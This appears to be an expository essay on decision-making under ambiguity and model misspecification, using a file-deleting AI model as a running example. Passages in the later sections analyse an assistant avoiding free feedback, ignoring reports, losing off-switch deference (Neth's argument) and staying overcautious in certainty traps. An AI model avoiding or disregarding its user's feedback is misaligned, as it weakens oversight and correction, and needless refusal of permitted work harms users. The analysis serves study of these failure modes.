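Well-chosen questions help an assistant decide between its models of the user, but not if every model is wrong. The assistant that allowed only for strict users, who want 60 per cent of deletions, and relaxed ones, who want 90 per cent, met a user who wanted 78 per cent. The labels settled which of these models was better, but the assistant had no way to conclude that both were wrong.

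Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate ambiguity from fear of misspecification. Their decision-maker starts with a set of *structured models*, each with some rationale, such as the rival climate models available to a policy-maker. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which of these is right. Fear of misspecification is the worry that all of them are simplifications and none is exactly true. To guard against that, the decision-maker also considers *unstructured models*, which are arbitrary probability distributions with no rationale, and gives them less influence the further they are from the structured ones. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* makes the same distinction, describing ambiguity as doubt about the prior and misspecification as doubt about the likelihoods.

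### A price on pessimism

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this fear into economics from control engineering, in the form of *multiplier preferences*. An agent with a single model *q* values an action at

$$V_\kappa(a)=\min_p\Big\{\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)+\kappa\,R(p\,\|\,q)\Big\},\qquad R(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

It is as if an opponent replaced *q* with whichever distribution *p* made the action look worst, but incurred a penalty for the change. The penalty is *κ* times *R*, the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence). A high *κ* means that the agent trusts its model.

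Suppose the assistant's model gives a 90 per cent chance that the user wants a deletion, and the opponent's penalty is 5 per unit of relative entropy. The opponent lowers the chance to about 77 per cent, because going further would add more to the penalty than it took off the deletion's value. At 77 per cent the deletion is worth −0.16. The change has a relative entropy of 0.073, so the penalty is 0.37, and adding it gives a total of 0.21. This is less than the 0.5 the deletion is worth under the model, but it is still positive, so the assistant deletes the files.

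For two outcomes the minimum has a simple formula:

$$V_\kappa=-\kappa\ln\!\big(0.9\,e^{-1/\kappa}+0.1\,e^{4/\kappa}\big).$$

| Price *κ* | Opponent's choice of *p* | Value of deleting |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.63 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.06 | −1.76 |

The assistant stops deleting when the penalty per unit of relative entropy falls below about 3.3. As the penalty approaches zero, the value of deleting approaches −4, the worst outcome the model allows. The opponent can't add outcomes the model rules out, because that would make the relative entropy infinite. An assistant whose model assigns zero probability to an unwanted deletion therefore shows no caution, however low the penalty.

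The formula applies an exponential penalty to each *outcome*, while the smooth model penalizes disagreement between the models' *expected utilities*. Hashidate showed that learning removes this disagreement. Under multiplier preferences, the penalty remains even when only one model is left, because the outcome is still uncertain. At a price of 2, the assistant declines both the deletion (−0.50) and the opposite side of the bet (−0.81). Earlier, declining both sides was a sign of ambiguity aversion, but this assistant does so with only one model, so the test cannot distinguish ambiguity aversion from fear of misspecification.

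With several models, the agent also needs a way to combine them. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' main criterion uses the least favourable structured model, and turns into the worst-case rule when the price has no limit. Another option is to average over the models. If the assistant is 90 per cent sure that the user is relaxed, the four combinations value a deletion as follows:

| | Trusts its models | Price of 5 |
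|---|---|---|
| Averages over the models | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Uses the worst model | −1.00 | −1.62 |

If the assistant learns which model is best and drops the other, the two rows become the same. The two columns still differ.

### Letting the price depend on the evidence

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that trusts its models more when they have explained the past well. The agent averages over its models and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. Its *concern for misspecification* is the inverse of the price, and in the central version of the theory, after *t* observations, it equals

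$$\frac{1}{\kappa_t}=\frac{1}{c\,t}\,\ln\frac{\text{highest probability any distribution gives the data}}{\text{highest probability any of the models gives the data}}.$$

The logarithm divided by *t* is the models' average misfit, and the constant *c* sets how much misfit the agent tolerates. Observations are independent under the comparison distributions, so for a series of approvals and rejections, the best-fitting one has a probability of approval equal to the observed approval rate.

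With the 78 per cent user, the average misfit settles at 0.062. If *c* is 0.1, the penalty settles at 1.6 and the assistant leaves the files alone, even though it is certain that "relaxed" is the better of its two models. If the user really is relaxed, the misfit falls to zero, the penalty rises without limit, and the assistant deletes the files. Both choices are right, but if *c* is above about 0.2, the assistant deletes the 78 per cent user's files too.

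The rule also makes the assistant more cautious when feedback is better than the model predicts. A user who approves everything fits the relaxed model badly, with a misfit of 0.105, so with *c* at 0.1 the assistant never deletes anything for her. It deletes only if the approval rate is between about 82 and 96 per cent. Fear of misspecification favours options with a certain payoff, whether or not they are right. In Lanzani's example, a buyer bids too little because her model leaves out the fact that sellers ask more for better goods. Distrusting the model gives her even less reason to bid.

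Lanzani justifies the rule with two requirements. The first, safety, is that an agent should earn, on average, at least about as much as it could guarantee itself no matter what happens. The second, consistency, is that if one of the agent's models is right or nearly right, the agent should do about as well as if it had known the truth.

A coin example shows how a Bayesian can fail the first. A gambler can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, and each bet wins or loses 1. The gambler thinks the chance of heads is either 90 or 40 per cent, but it is actually 60. The 40 per cent model is closer to the truth, so a Bayesian gambler becomes certain of it, keeps betting on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average. A gambler who follows Lanzani's rule eventually stays out if *c* is below 0.2.

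Lanzani proves that for any decision problem in which one model fits best whatever the agent does, and a technical continuity condition holds, some value of *c* meets both requirements to within a chosen tolerance. The right value can differ from problem to problem, so the designer still has to choose it.

### Three kinds of long-run behaviour

What happens in the long run depends on how fast concern grows compared with the average misfit. Lanzani's main theorem covers an agent that settles on one action whose consequences none of its models describes exactly:

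| Concern compared with average misfit | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| becomes negligible | expected utility, using the closest models |
| stays proportional | robust control, at a price of *c* divided by the remaining misfit |
| outgrows it | worst case over everything the models allow |

*Robust control* here means multiplier preferences with a finite penalty on departures from the model. An agent in the last row might divide the logarithm by √*t* instead of *t*, so that its concern eventually grows without limit even if the misfit is small. Lanzani compares this agent to people who expect small samples to match the true odds closely. The agent is also more pessimistic than the worst-case rule applied to the two models. That rule would value a deletion at −1, its value for a strict user, while this agent values it at −4.

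The difference matters even when the models are nearly right. Suppose the user wants 89 per cent of the deletions, so each is worth 0.45 and the relaxed model is wrong by one percentage point. With concern proportional to misfit and *c* at 0.1, the price settles at about 185 and the assistant deletes the files, whereas an assistant that divides by √*t* ends up refusing for ever.

If one of the models exactly describes the consequences of the action the agent settles on, the agent ends up maximising expected utility, provided that its concern that the models are wrong falls to zero whenever the average misfit does. The agent may still be wrong about actions it no longer takes.

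Some experimental evidence fits the middle row. Lanzani cites a study by Esponda and colleagues in which people who neglected base rates still relied partly on their mistaken model after 200 rounds. Their average choices lay between what would be best if that model were right and what would be best if all outcomes were equally likely. They no longer fully trusted the model, but they had not replaced it with the frequencies they had seen. The study was not designed to test Lanzani's theory.

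### Cycles of caution and confidence

The theorem assumes that the agent settles on one action, but the agent might never do so. Lanzani's example is a central bank choosing between a conservative and an aggressive monetary policy. The bank's model doesn't account for the greater variability of inflation under aggressive policy. While policy is conservative, the model fits well, the bank's concern falls, and aggressive policy starts to look worthwhile. Once the bank switches, inflation varies in ways the model can't explain, so concern rises and the bank switches back. If *c* is small enough, the bank can't settle on either policy.

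An assistant could go through the same cycle if its user reacted differently to proposed and completed deletions. Suppose she approves 90 per cent of the deletions the assistant only lists, but inspects the folder after it deletes files and approves only 78 per cent. The assistant's model predicts 90 per cent in both cases. With *c* at 0.1, a period of listing restores the assistant's trust in the model, and a run of deletions lowers it again. In the long run it deletes on about 49 per cent of occasions.

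At that rate, its concern is just high enough to make deleting and holding back equally attractive. Lanzani proves in general that if the share of time spent on each action settles, the agent is indifferent between the actions it keeps using. The assistant therefore has little reason to break the cycle. But it never stops deleting for good, and the user loses an average of 0.1 on every deletion.

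### When caution fades without evidence

Hansen and Sargent (2005) show in *Robust estimation and control under commitment* that whether a fixed penalty for distorting the model keeps an agent cautious over time depends on how the agent discounts the future. In their setup, a payoff at date *t* has weight *β<sup>t</sup>*, with *β* below 1, while the opponent's penalty for distorting the model at that date has weight *ρ<sup>t</sup>*.

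If *ρ* is 1, the agent discounts payoffs but not the penalty. Distorting the distant future then costs the opponent as much as ever but does less and less damage, so the opponent gradually stops. The effective price at date *t* is

$$\kappa_t=\frac{\kappa}{\beta^{t}},$$

which grows without limit. In Hansen and Sargent's worked case, with linear dynamics and quadratic payoffs, the agent's decision rule converges to that of an agent who trusts the model completely.

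An assistant whose model gives each deletion a 90 per cent chance of being wanted, with a starting price of 2 and a *β* of 0.95, holds back at first. By date 10 the price has passed 3.3 and the assistant starts deleting, even if nobody has given it any labels. A developer could easily mistake this change for learning.

The agent's concern persists if it discounts the penalty at the same rate as payoffs, because the penalty's effective weight then stays at *κ*. Hansen and Sargent take this approach in a companion paper, *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment* (2007), where the agent and its opponent choose again at each date instead of fixing their plans at the start. The drawback is that the agent's worst-case beliefs about hidden facts become inconsistent over time.

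The inconsistency arises because the opponent distorts beliefs in whatever direction lowers the remaining payoffs. If the assistant's remaining decisions are all deletions, the worst case is that the user is strict, but if tomorrow's remaining decisions are bets that she does not want deletions, the worst case becomes that she is relaxed. The assistant's belief about her has then changed without new evidence, which could not happen under Bayes' rule with a single prior.

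According to Hansen and Sargent, beliefs about observable signals do not have this problem. That helps an AI assistant only a little, because the signals it observes are labels, while what the user wants is hidden. *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems* (Hansen, Mayer and Sargent, 2010) compares four versions of the game between the agent and its opponent. In three of them, the worst-case beliefs about hidden states are inconsistent. The fourth is set up so that they are consistent.

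### Corrections the assistant did not expect

Lanzani's examples are central banks, taxpayers and firms, so applying the theory to an AI that learns from corrections is an inference. If the theory carries over, an AI whose model of its overseers predicts their corrections well will lose its concern about misspecification, and corrections it can't explain will restore that concern.

An assistant's doubt about its models depends on how far the rate of corrections differs from what they predict, not on the rate alone. If a strict user rejects 40 per cent of proposed deletions and the assistant expects this, it has no reason to distrust its models. It still holds back, because deletion has a poor expected outcome under its best model. An assistant whose best model predicts a 10 per cent rejection rate will doubt its models more if the actual rate is 22 per cent, even though it is corrected about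 half as often.

After a long and successful record, caution returns slowly. Suppose an assistant with *c* at 0.1 has seen 100 labels, 90 of them approvals, and the user then starts rejecting everything. It stops deleting after 10 rejections in a row. If it had seen 1,000 labels with the same approval rate, it would stop only after 99 rejections, losing almost 400 at −4 each. The rule averages misfit over the whole record, so each new surprise changes the average less as the record grows. This averaging makes sense if the way outcomes depend on the agent's actions never changes, as Lanzani's agent assumes. A designer who expects users to change could measure misfit only over recent labels, but Lanzani's guarantees would no longer apply.

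Hansen and Sargent (2010) describe a more suspicious learner, a consumer who is choosing between models but fears that they are misspecified. This makes the consumer pessimistic, so good news seems temporary and bad news seems lasting. An assistant built this way would presumably respond faster to the sudden rejections and take longer to trust a run of approvals.

A more serious limitation is that Lanzani's agent observes the outcomes that determine its payoff, whereas the assistant sees only labels and its payoff depends on what the user wants. An assistant that takes every approval from the lenient overseers as genuine will predict their labels perfectly and lose its concern, even if the deletions do harm on average. So this kind of caution protects against a model that predicts labels badly, but not against labels of unknown reliability.

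### Should the penalty be permanent?

A fixed penalty does not adjust to evidence. If the penalty is fixed at 2, an assistant whose user wants 90 per cent of the deletions still holds back after a million labels that match its model, and gives up 0.5 each time. Lanzani notes that neither a fixed penalty nor ordinary expected utility can satisfy both safety and consistency.

One reply is that a good record in familiar situations doesn't guarantee success in new ones. Suppose nine in ten of the proposed deletions were photographs and the rest were spreadsheets, and the user approved all the photograph deletions and rejected all the spreadsheet deletions. A model that ignores file types and predicts 90 per cent approval has no misfit. If the assistant then gets a folder of spreadsheets, every deletion will result in a loss of 4. Lanzani acknowledges that work on robust control often drops the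 assumption of an unchanging environment, and without that assumption a fixed penalty is easier to defend.

I think the reply justifies lasting caution about unfamiliar requests, but not about the thousandth photograph. Lanzani's rule can't produce this caution, because it measures how badly the models fit past data, and a new kind of request has none. A designer could make the assistant cautious about each new kind of request at first, and less cautious as a record builds up for that kind. The assistant would then have to recognise when a request is new, which is difficult if its model leaves out the feature that makes the request different.

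Hansen, Mayer and Sargent use *detection-error probabilities* to set the strength of the fear that the model is wrong. These probabilities also suggest how quickly to raise the penalty on the opponent as labels accumulate, since the aim is to guard against alternatives that the available data could not easily distinguish from the model. At a penalty of 5, the opponent replaces a 90 per cent chance with 77 per cent. With 10 labels, a likelihood-ratio test between the two picks the wrong one about 28 per cent of the time, so the alternative deserves to be taken seriously. With 100 labels, the error rate is below 4 per cent, and the same penalty would make the assistant guard against a user whom its data have nearly ruled out.

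## Whether an ambiguity-averse agent will seek feedback

So far the assistant has received a label for every proposal, whether or not it acted. In practice, it may have to ask for feedback, or act and see how the user reacts. Whether its caution lasts then depends partly on whether it seeks feedback.

An expected-utility maximiser never expects free information to leave it worse off, but an ambiguity-averse agent sometimes does. The ambiguity-averse agent may also avoid the actions from which it would learn the most.

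### Why free information is worth having

The statistician I. J. Good proved the standard result in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Suppose an agent can find out which of several events *E* is true before it chooses an action *a*. Good's theorem says that

$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid E]\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_E p(E)\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid E].$$

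The left-hand side is the value of learning before choosing, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing now. Bradley and Steele (2016) summarise the proof in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* by saying that an average of maximums is always at least as high as the maximum average. The agent gains whenever some possible answer would change its choice.

The earlier user wanted every photograph deleted and no spreadsheets, and nine in every ten files proposed for deletion were photographs. An assistant that can't see the file type values each deletion at 0.5. If it can check the type first, it deletes the photographs, leaves the spreadsheets and earns 0.9 per file on average.

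The theorem needs several assumptions. The agent has a single probability distribution and maximises expected utility. It is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Learning is also free, in the sense that it changes neither the available actions nor how much their outcomes are worth. (Hearing the end of a novel you are reading isn't free in this sense, because it spoils the book.)

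Ambiguity aversion breaks the first assumption of Good's proof. In the proof, the agent uses the same distribution *p* to choose after each answer and to average over the answers beforehand, so it always approves in advance of what it will do later. A worst-case agent may use one distribution to evaluate its plan and another to make each later choice, so it can foresee that learning will lead it to choices it now thinks are bad.

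### A report that makes the agent less sure

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and *X* is an independent event with an unknown probability *q*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can't see the coin or *X*, but it can ask whether they "agree", meaning that either the coin landed heads and *X* happened, or it landed tails and *X* did not.

Before the report, the probability of heads is 1/2. If the report is "agree", Bayes' rule gives

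$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{\tfrac12 q}{\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)}=q.$$

If the report is "disagree", the probability of heads is 1 − *q*. Since *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads could be too, whichever report arrives. This widening is called *dilation*.

Bradley and Steele use an equivalent example with two urns to show how dilation can make an agent avoid evidence. In the coin version, suppose a bet pays 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Without the report, the bet is worth 1, so the agent takes it. After either report, its expected value could be anything from −1 to 3, so a worst-case agent declines and gets 0. If the agent foresees this, it will pay any amount below 1 to avoid the report.

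Yet each distribution in the agent's belief set, taken alone, makes getting the report at least as good as not getting it. Bradley and Steele explain this by imagining a committee whose members each hold one of the distributions. A member who is sure that *X* happened would bet after "agree" and decline after "disagree", and would expect to earn 1.5. A member who is sure that *X* did not happen would do the reverse and expect the same. But neither controls what the committee does after the report. If the committee follows the worst-case rule, it will decline the bet either way, so both members vote to avoid the report.

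The same thing can happen to the assistant. Suppose it knows from long experience that the user wants 90 per cent of the proposed deletions, so it deletes the files and expects to earn 0.5 each time. The user and a colleague have each marked today's proposal, and the assistant can find out only whether their marks match. The colleague's marks are independent of the user's, and the colleague approves somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent of proposals. If the marks match, the probability that the user wants the deletion is

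$$\frac{0.9q}{0.9q+0.1(1-q)},$$

where *q* is the colleague's approval rate. This runs from 0.69 to 0.97, and the range is the same if the marks differ. The lowest value of deleting the files is now −0.54, so the assistant holds back whatever it finds out. It would give up anything less than 0.5 to avoid looking.

Only an assistant that currently intends to act has this reason to avoid free information. An assistant that intends to hold back, which is worth 0, will switch to acting only if acting has positive expected value under every distribution in its updated belief set. Learning therefore can't make it worse off under any of those distributions. This is unfortunate for designers, because the information an assistant avoids might have stopped it from acting.

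Dilation also depends on what the assistant asks. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, emphasise that it can occur only if the agent's evidence leaves open some dependence between the two events. In the coin example, heads is independent of *X*, but it is independent of the report only when *q* is exactly 1/2. If the assistant knew that a report had nothing to do with the user's wishes, its estimate would not move. If it asked her directly and knew her error rate, its estimate would move to a single new value. Its estimate can dilate when an answer is relevant in an unknown way. If the assistant asks whether a folder is important, for example, "yes" might mean that the user wants it tidied or that she wants nobody to touch it.

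### Neth's argument about learning human preferences

Neth applies results like Bradley and Steele's to AI and argues that an assistant with imprecise probabilities may not value learning about our preferences. We would then lose the guarantee that it will defer in the off-switch game.

One reply, which Neth credits to a referee, is that designers should avoid these decision rules if they are risky and accept that AI agents won't be sensitive to ambiguity. Neth thinks this would be a significant drawback for people who want their assistants to share their dislike of ambiguity.

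The argument is stronger for learning than for deferring, since even the worst-case version of Rob asked Alice before booking the hotel. Neth's conclusion applies best to an assistant that learns about people's preferences and then acts on its own judgement, as in the example with the colleague. Such an assistant might still let the user veto a deletion but avoid surveying her opinions.

Maximising expected utility doesn't fully solve the problem either. Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and Neth doubts that a sophisticated AI would be. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and an AI might realise that its updating mechanism could fail. Neth points out that, for any positive probability of such a failure, there is some situation in which an agent that maximises expected utility would reject free information. The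 argument doesn't show how common these situations are.

### Ways to avoid the conflict

The simplest remedy is to receive the report and ignore it. Bradley and Steele remark that any sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay to avoid it. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent that represents its uncertainty with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information. But once a worst-case agent has updated on the report, it no longer prefers to ignore it. A designer could make the assistant commit to its original plan, but an assistant that can disregard inconvenient feedback is hardly safer than one that avoids it.

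Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive decision rule, which rules out an action only if some other action is better under every distribution. After the coin report, this rule allows the agent either to bet or to decline. They prove that the rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows this.

But the designer still has to decide what the assistant does when the rule allows several actions. Suppose the default is to hold back, as a cautious designer might want. The assistant then knows it will decline the coin bet after either report, so looking is worth 0 and paying a small fee not to look is worth nearly 1. Paying is better under every distribution, so the assistant pays the fee after all.

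The main reply to the problem is to make the agent's plans consistent over time, or *dynamically consistent*. Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, explain that prior-by-prior updating fails to do this because the worst cases after different reports may come from different priors. In the deletion example, the worst case is that the colleague approves 20 per cent of proposals after matching marks, but 80 per cent after differing marks. No single prior in the original belief set makes holding back the best choice in both cases.

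The solution is to add distributions to the set by "pasting" together beliefs from different priors. One such distribution uses the 20 per cent colleague after matching marks and the 80 per cent colleague after differing marks. A set that contains every such combination is called *rectangular*. With a rectangular set, the plan that is best at the start remains best after every report. Free information is then harmless, because the agent can plan to ignore a report and will stick to that plan if it was the best one.

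This consistency requires adding the pasted distribution to the belief set. Under that distribution, the user wants the deletion with probability 0.69 whatever the report contains, so the overall probability is also 0.69. Including this distribution lowers the worst-case value of deletion to −0.54 before the assistant sees the report. The assistant no longer gives up value to avoid the report, but only because it now holds back from deleting from the start. It no longer acts on its well-founded estimate of 90 per cent, and so forgoes an average gain of 0.5 per deletion.

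The enlarged set also depends on what the assistant might learn and when. Without the report about the colleague, there would be nothing to paste, and 90 per cent would remain the only estimate. Epstein and Ji suggest that the enlarged set represents both the probability laws the agent thinks possible and its reasoning about its later choices. A designer who takes the set to represent only what the assistant believes about the user will therefore think the assistant knows less than it does.

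Another approach keeps the belief set unchanged and lets the agent anticipate its own inconsistency. *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) does this with the smooth ambiguity model. In one example, an agent bets twice on draws from an urn. One-third of the balls are black, either 5/12 or 1/4 are yellow, with equal weight on each possibility, and the rest are green. The agent can bet on black or yellow, and for a small fee it can see the colour of the first ball while betting on black.

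Before the first draw, the agent likes the plan of paying the fee and then betting on yellow if the first ball is yellow. It values the second bet under this plan at 0.336, compared with 0.333 for always betting on black. But after seeing a yellow ball, it would still dislike the ambiguity and value a bet on yellow at only 0.321, so it would bet on black. Since it foresees this, it doesn't pay the fee. An expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs would value a bet on yellow at 0.354 after seeing a yellow ball, and follow the plan.

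Epstein and Ji object to prescribing rules like this because they find it unclear why anyone would advise a decision-maker to adopt a criterion that produces inconsistent plans and then to act strategically against their future selves. They also admit that their own approach is limited, since consistency over time makes sense only if nothing happens that the agent had not considered possible. An assistant that keeps receiving new kinds of request can't assume this.

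### How much learning is worth paying for

Even when plans are consistent, ambiguity affects how much an agent will pay to learn. Epstein and Ji study this with a version of Ellsberg's two urns. The risky urn is half red and half blue. In the ambiguous urn, the share of red balls is either 1/2 + *α* or 1/2 − *α*. The agent's probability that the urn favours red ranges from (1 − *ε*)/2 to (1 + *ε*)/2, so *ε* measures the ambiguity. Before betting, the agent can watch a noisy signal that drifts towards the true bias, at a cost of *c* per unit of time.

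The agent uses the worst-case rule with a rectangular belief set. Epstein and Ji prove that it refuses to learn anything if (1 + *ε*)/2 is at least *r̂*, where

$$2\ln\frac{\hat r}{1-\hat r}-\frac{1}{\hat r}+\frac{1}{1-\hat r}=\frac{2\alpha^3}{c\,\sigma^2}$$

and *σ* is the amount of noise. The threshold rises if the bias is larger, because knowing its direction is then worth more, and falls if the signal is noisier or more expensive.

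Below the threshold, *more* ambiguity makes the agent sample for longer. Above it, the agent bets on the risky urn straight away. The following figures use their formulas with *c* = 0.01 and *σ* = 1, and give the average sampling time when the urn is in fact evenly split:

| Bias *α* | Threshold for *ε* | Sampling time with no ambiguity | Just below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
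| 1/8 | 0.049 | 0.607 | 0.609 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.356 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 0 |

In the first row, ambiguity adds negligible sampling, and the agent rejects learning even when its probability that the urn favours red ranges only from 0.475 to 0.525. In the second row, the agent tolerates much more ambiguity before rejecting learning, and the ambiguity makes it sample for up to 23 per cent longer.

Both effects have the same source. An agent that wants to learn treats an uninformative signal as the worst case, so it expects to wait longer for convincing evidence. Ambiguity also makes bets on the ambiguous urn less attractive, so it takes stronger evidence to change the agent's choice. Short samples therefore become useless and only long ones are worth collecting, until the burden of collecting even those outweighs their benefit.

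The refusal depends on learning having a cost, *c*. As *c* approaches zero, the threshold for *ε* approaches 1, so an agent with a rectangular set refuses to learn only in the most extreme case. The cost can be mental effort, which Epstein and Ji suggest could explain why some people in experiments passed up apparently free chances to learn about an ambiguous urn. For an assistant, it might be delay or annoying the user with an interruption.

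They also study an agent that samples before deciding which of two hypotheses is true. If every Bayesian whose prior is in the belief set would stop and accept the same hypothesis, the agent does so too. But with symmetric payoffs, the agent may stop even when all of those Bayesians would continue. So even if a designer checks each prior separately and finds that all of them favour asking the user another question, the assistant may not ask it.

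### The certainty trap

In Epstein and Ji's model, the agent learns first and acts once. An assistant more often learns by acting, so the information it receives depends on what it does. Battigalli and colleagues study this case with an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly, updates by Bayes' rule, and evaluates actions with the smooth ambiguity model.

They prove that if at least one of the agent's models eventually predicts the observable results of its behaviour correctly, its beliefs and actions settle into a *self-confirming equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, the agent's action is the best one for a single period given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the results of that action. Its beliefs about other actions may be wrong, and it never finds out because it doesn't take them.

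The main example is an urn in which one-third of the balls are black and the share of yellow balls is 2/3, 1/3 or 0 under three equally weighted models. In every round, the agent bets on black or yellow and learns only whether it has won. A bet on black wins a third of the time under all three models, so the agent learns nothing from it. A bet on yellow is informative but ambiguous.

One strategy is to bet on yellow once, keep betting on yellow if that bet wins, and otherwise switch permanently to black. An ambiguity-neutral agent prefers this to always betting on black if it cares about the future, since yellow is on average as likely as black to win the first round. An ambiguity-averse agent must be more patient to try yellow. Let *δ* be the weight it gives to the next round relative to the current one, and let *φ(x)* = −*e*<sup>−*λx*</sup>. With *λ* = 1, it tries yellow if *δ* is above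 about 0.35. With *λ* = 10, *δ* must be above about 0.87. If two-thirds of the balls are yellow, an agent that never tries yellow will keep winning only half as often as it could.

Battigalli and colleagues call such outcomes "certainty traps". They show that when only one action is ambiguous, the ambiguity-averse agent settles on an action at least as fast as an ambiguity-neutral agent with the same prior. They also show that whenever the ambiguity-averse agent ends up with the action that is truly best, the neutral agent does too.

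Ambiguity aversion makes the trap more likely, but it is not necessary for it. In the urn example, when yellow is the better colour, even an agent that tries yellow will lose its first bet a third of the time, and under this strategy it then abandons yellow for good. When only one action is ambiguous, an ambiguity-neutral agent with suitable beliefs could get stuck in any action that an ambiguity-averse agent can.

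The agent avoids the trap if it gets the same feedback whatever it does. Battigalli and colleagues prove that the agent then settles on the truly best action, under the same condition on its models. The user's daily list of marked proposals gave the assistant this kind of feedback.

### When labels follow only from acting

Now suppose the user labels only the deletions the assistant makes. An assistant that applies the worst-case rule to each deletion separately, with estimates from 0.7 to 0.95, values deletion at −0.5 and leaves the files alone. It gets no label, so its estimates still run from 0.7 to 0.95 the next day. Its attitude and behaviour also stay the same, even if the user wants every one of the deletions.

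An assistant that plans ahead may decide that one deletion is worth the risk. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that the user wants either all deletions of a certain kind or none of them, so that a single label settles the question. Let *m* be the probability that she wants them. If there will be *N* opportunities, including the first, trying once and then doing whatever the label recommends is worth

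$$mN-4(1-m).$$

A Bayesian assistant uses its single value of *m*, while a worst-case assistant uses the lowest value in its belief set. The number of opportunities needed to justify a trial depends heavily on that value:

| Value of *m* used | Opportunities needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 37 |
| 0.01 | 397 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

Suppose the belief set runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and a Bayesian assistant uses the midpoint, 0.5. With 20 opportunities, the Bayesian tries a deletion even though it expects to lose 1.5 on that deletion. If the user wants the deletions, it earns 20 in total. If she doesn't, it loses 4 and stops. The worst-case assistant does nothing and earns 0 either way. With 40 opportunities, the worst-case assistant would experiment too, so a longer horizon can overcome the trap if every prior gives the favourable possibility a high enough probability.

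Priors that gave the relaxed user very little weight did much less harm when labels arrived regardless of what the assistant did. Lowering the minimum weight on that user from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million raised the number of approvals needed only from 9 to 36, because each label multiplies the odds. Here, the assistant has to try in order to get its first label, and it has only its starting beliefs to justify trying. With a minimum of 1 in a million, it needs about four million opportunities before it will try once.

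A Bayesian assistant can also get stuck if it is impatient and considers only the next deletion. Suppose it is 70 per cent sure that its user is relaxed and wants 90 per cent of deletions, rather than strict and wanting 60 per cent. It values a deletion at 0.05, so it goes ahead. If the first label is a rejection, which happens with one relaxed user in ten, its confidence that she is relaxed falls to 37 per cent. It then values a deletion at −0.45 and never makes another.

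This kind of feedback teaches an assistant that acts too readily to hold back, because its actions get rejected, but it doesn't correct one that is too cautious, because that assistant gets no labels. An assistant that has made no unwanted deletions for a year may have learned what the user wants, or it may never have tried to find out.

An agent that dislikes ambiguity still does little to remove it because, Battigalli and colleagues argue, wanting to buy information is different from wanting to experiment. Such an agent will typically pay more than an ambiguity-neutral one to be told which model is true, but experimenting means taking the ambiguous action itself. They cite experiments by Anderson in which people's willingness to pay for information and their low rate of experimentation did not fit expected-utility maximisation but did fit ambiguity aversion.

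The approval example shows the same contrast. Suppose the estimates run from 0.75 to 0.95, and the assistant can ask the user about a particular deletion and get an accurate answer. Without asking, the worst-case assistant holds back and gets 0. If it asks, it deletes the files only when she wants it to, which is worth at least 0.75, so it will give up as much as 0.75 for an answer. A Bayesian assistant at the midpoint, 0.85, would delete the files without asking, for an expected 0.25. Asking would raise this to 0.85, so it will give up at most 0.6. The worst-case assistant is more willing to ask, but less willing to find out by deleting something.

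A designer can therefore weaken the trap by giving the assistant less risky ways to learn. If the assistant could move files to a recoverable folder on its first attempt, the loss from an unwanted deletion might be 0.2 instead of 4. With a lowest *m* of 0.1, a trial would be worthwhile with 2 opportunities instead of 37. This works only if the user notices that the files are gone and says whether she wanted them deleted.

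## Learning agents built to assume the worst

A recoverable folder limits the harm a first attempt can do. The assistant could also escape the trap by watching someone else make the attempt. Researchers have built this idea into learning agents that plan for the worst, and have designed other pessimistic agents that explore without help. How long such agents stay cautious depends on why they are cautious. Feedback can make up for a shortage of data, but it may never change an assumption that the designer wrote into the agent's models.

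### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent with a list of *world-models*. Each one predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent gives every model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It also has a mentor, who may be a person or a program that the designers trust, and a list of models of how the mentor behaves. At every step, the agent does the following:

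1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a share *β* of the total.
2. It finds the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their posterior weights, and works out what the mentor would earn in that world.
4. It hands the decision to the mentor if that figure beats its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if its own figure is zero. Otherwise it follows its plan.

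The belief set consists of the models kept in the first step. Unlike Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent, this one has a single prior over its models. It is pessimistic because it ignores the weights of the models it keeps, so a model with 2 per cent of the weight can determine the plan.

Suppose the assistant starts with equal weight on two models of its user, a strict one in which the user wants 60 per cent of deletions and a relaxed one in which the user wants 90 per cent. Suppose also that it receives labels whatever it does. A Bayesian assistant starts deleting after two approvals in a row. With *β* at 0.95, the pessimistic assistant waits until the relaxed model has more than 95 per cent of the weight, which takes eight approvals in a row. It takes 12 with *β* at 0.99 and 18 at 0.999. This caution comes from scarce data and ends as labels accumulate.

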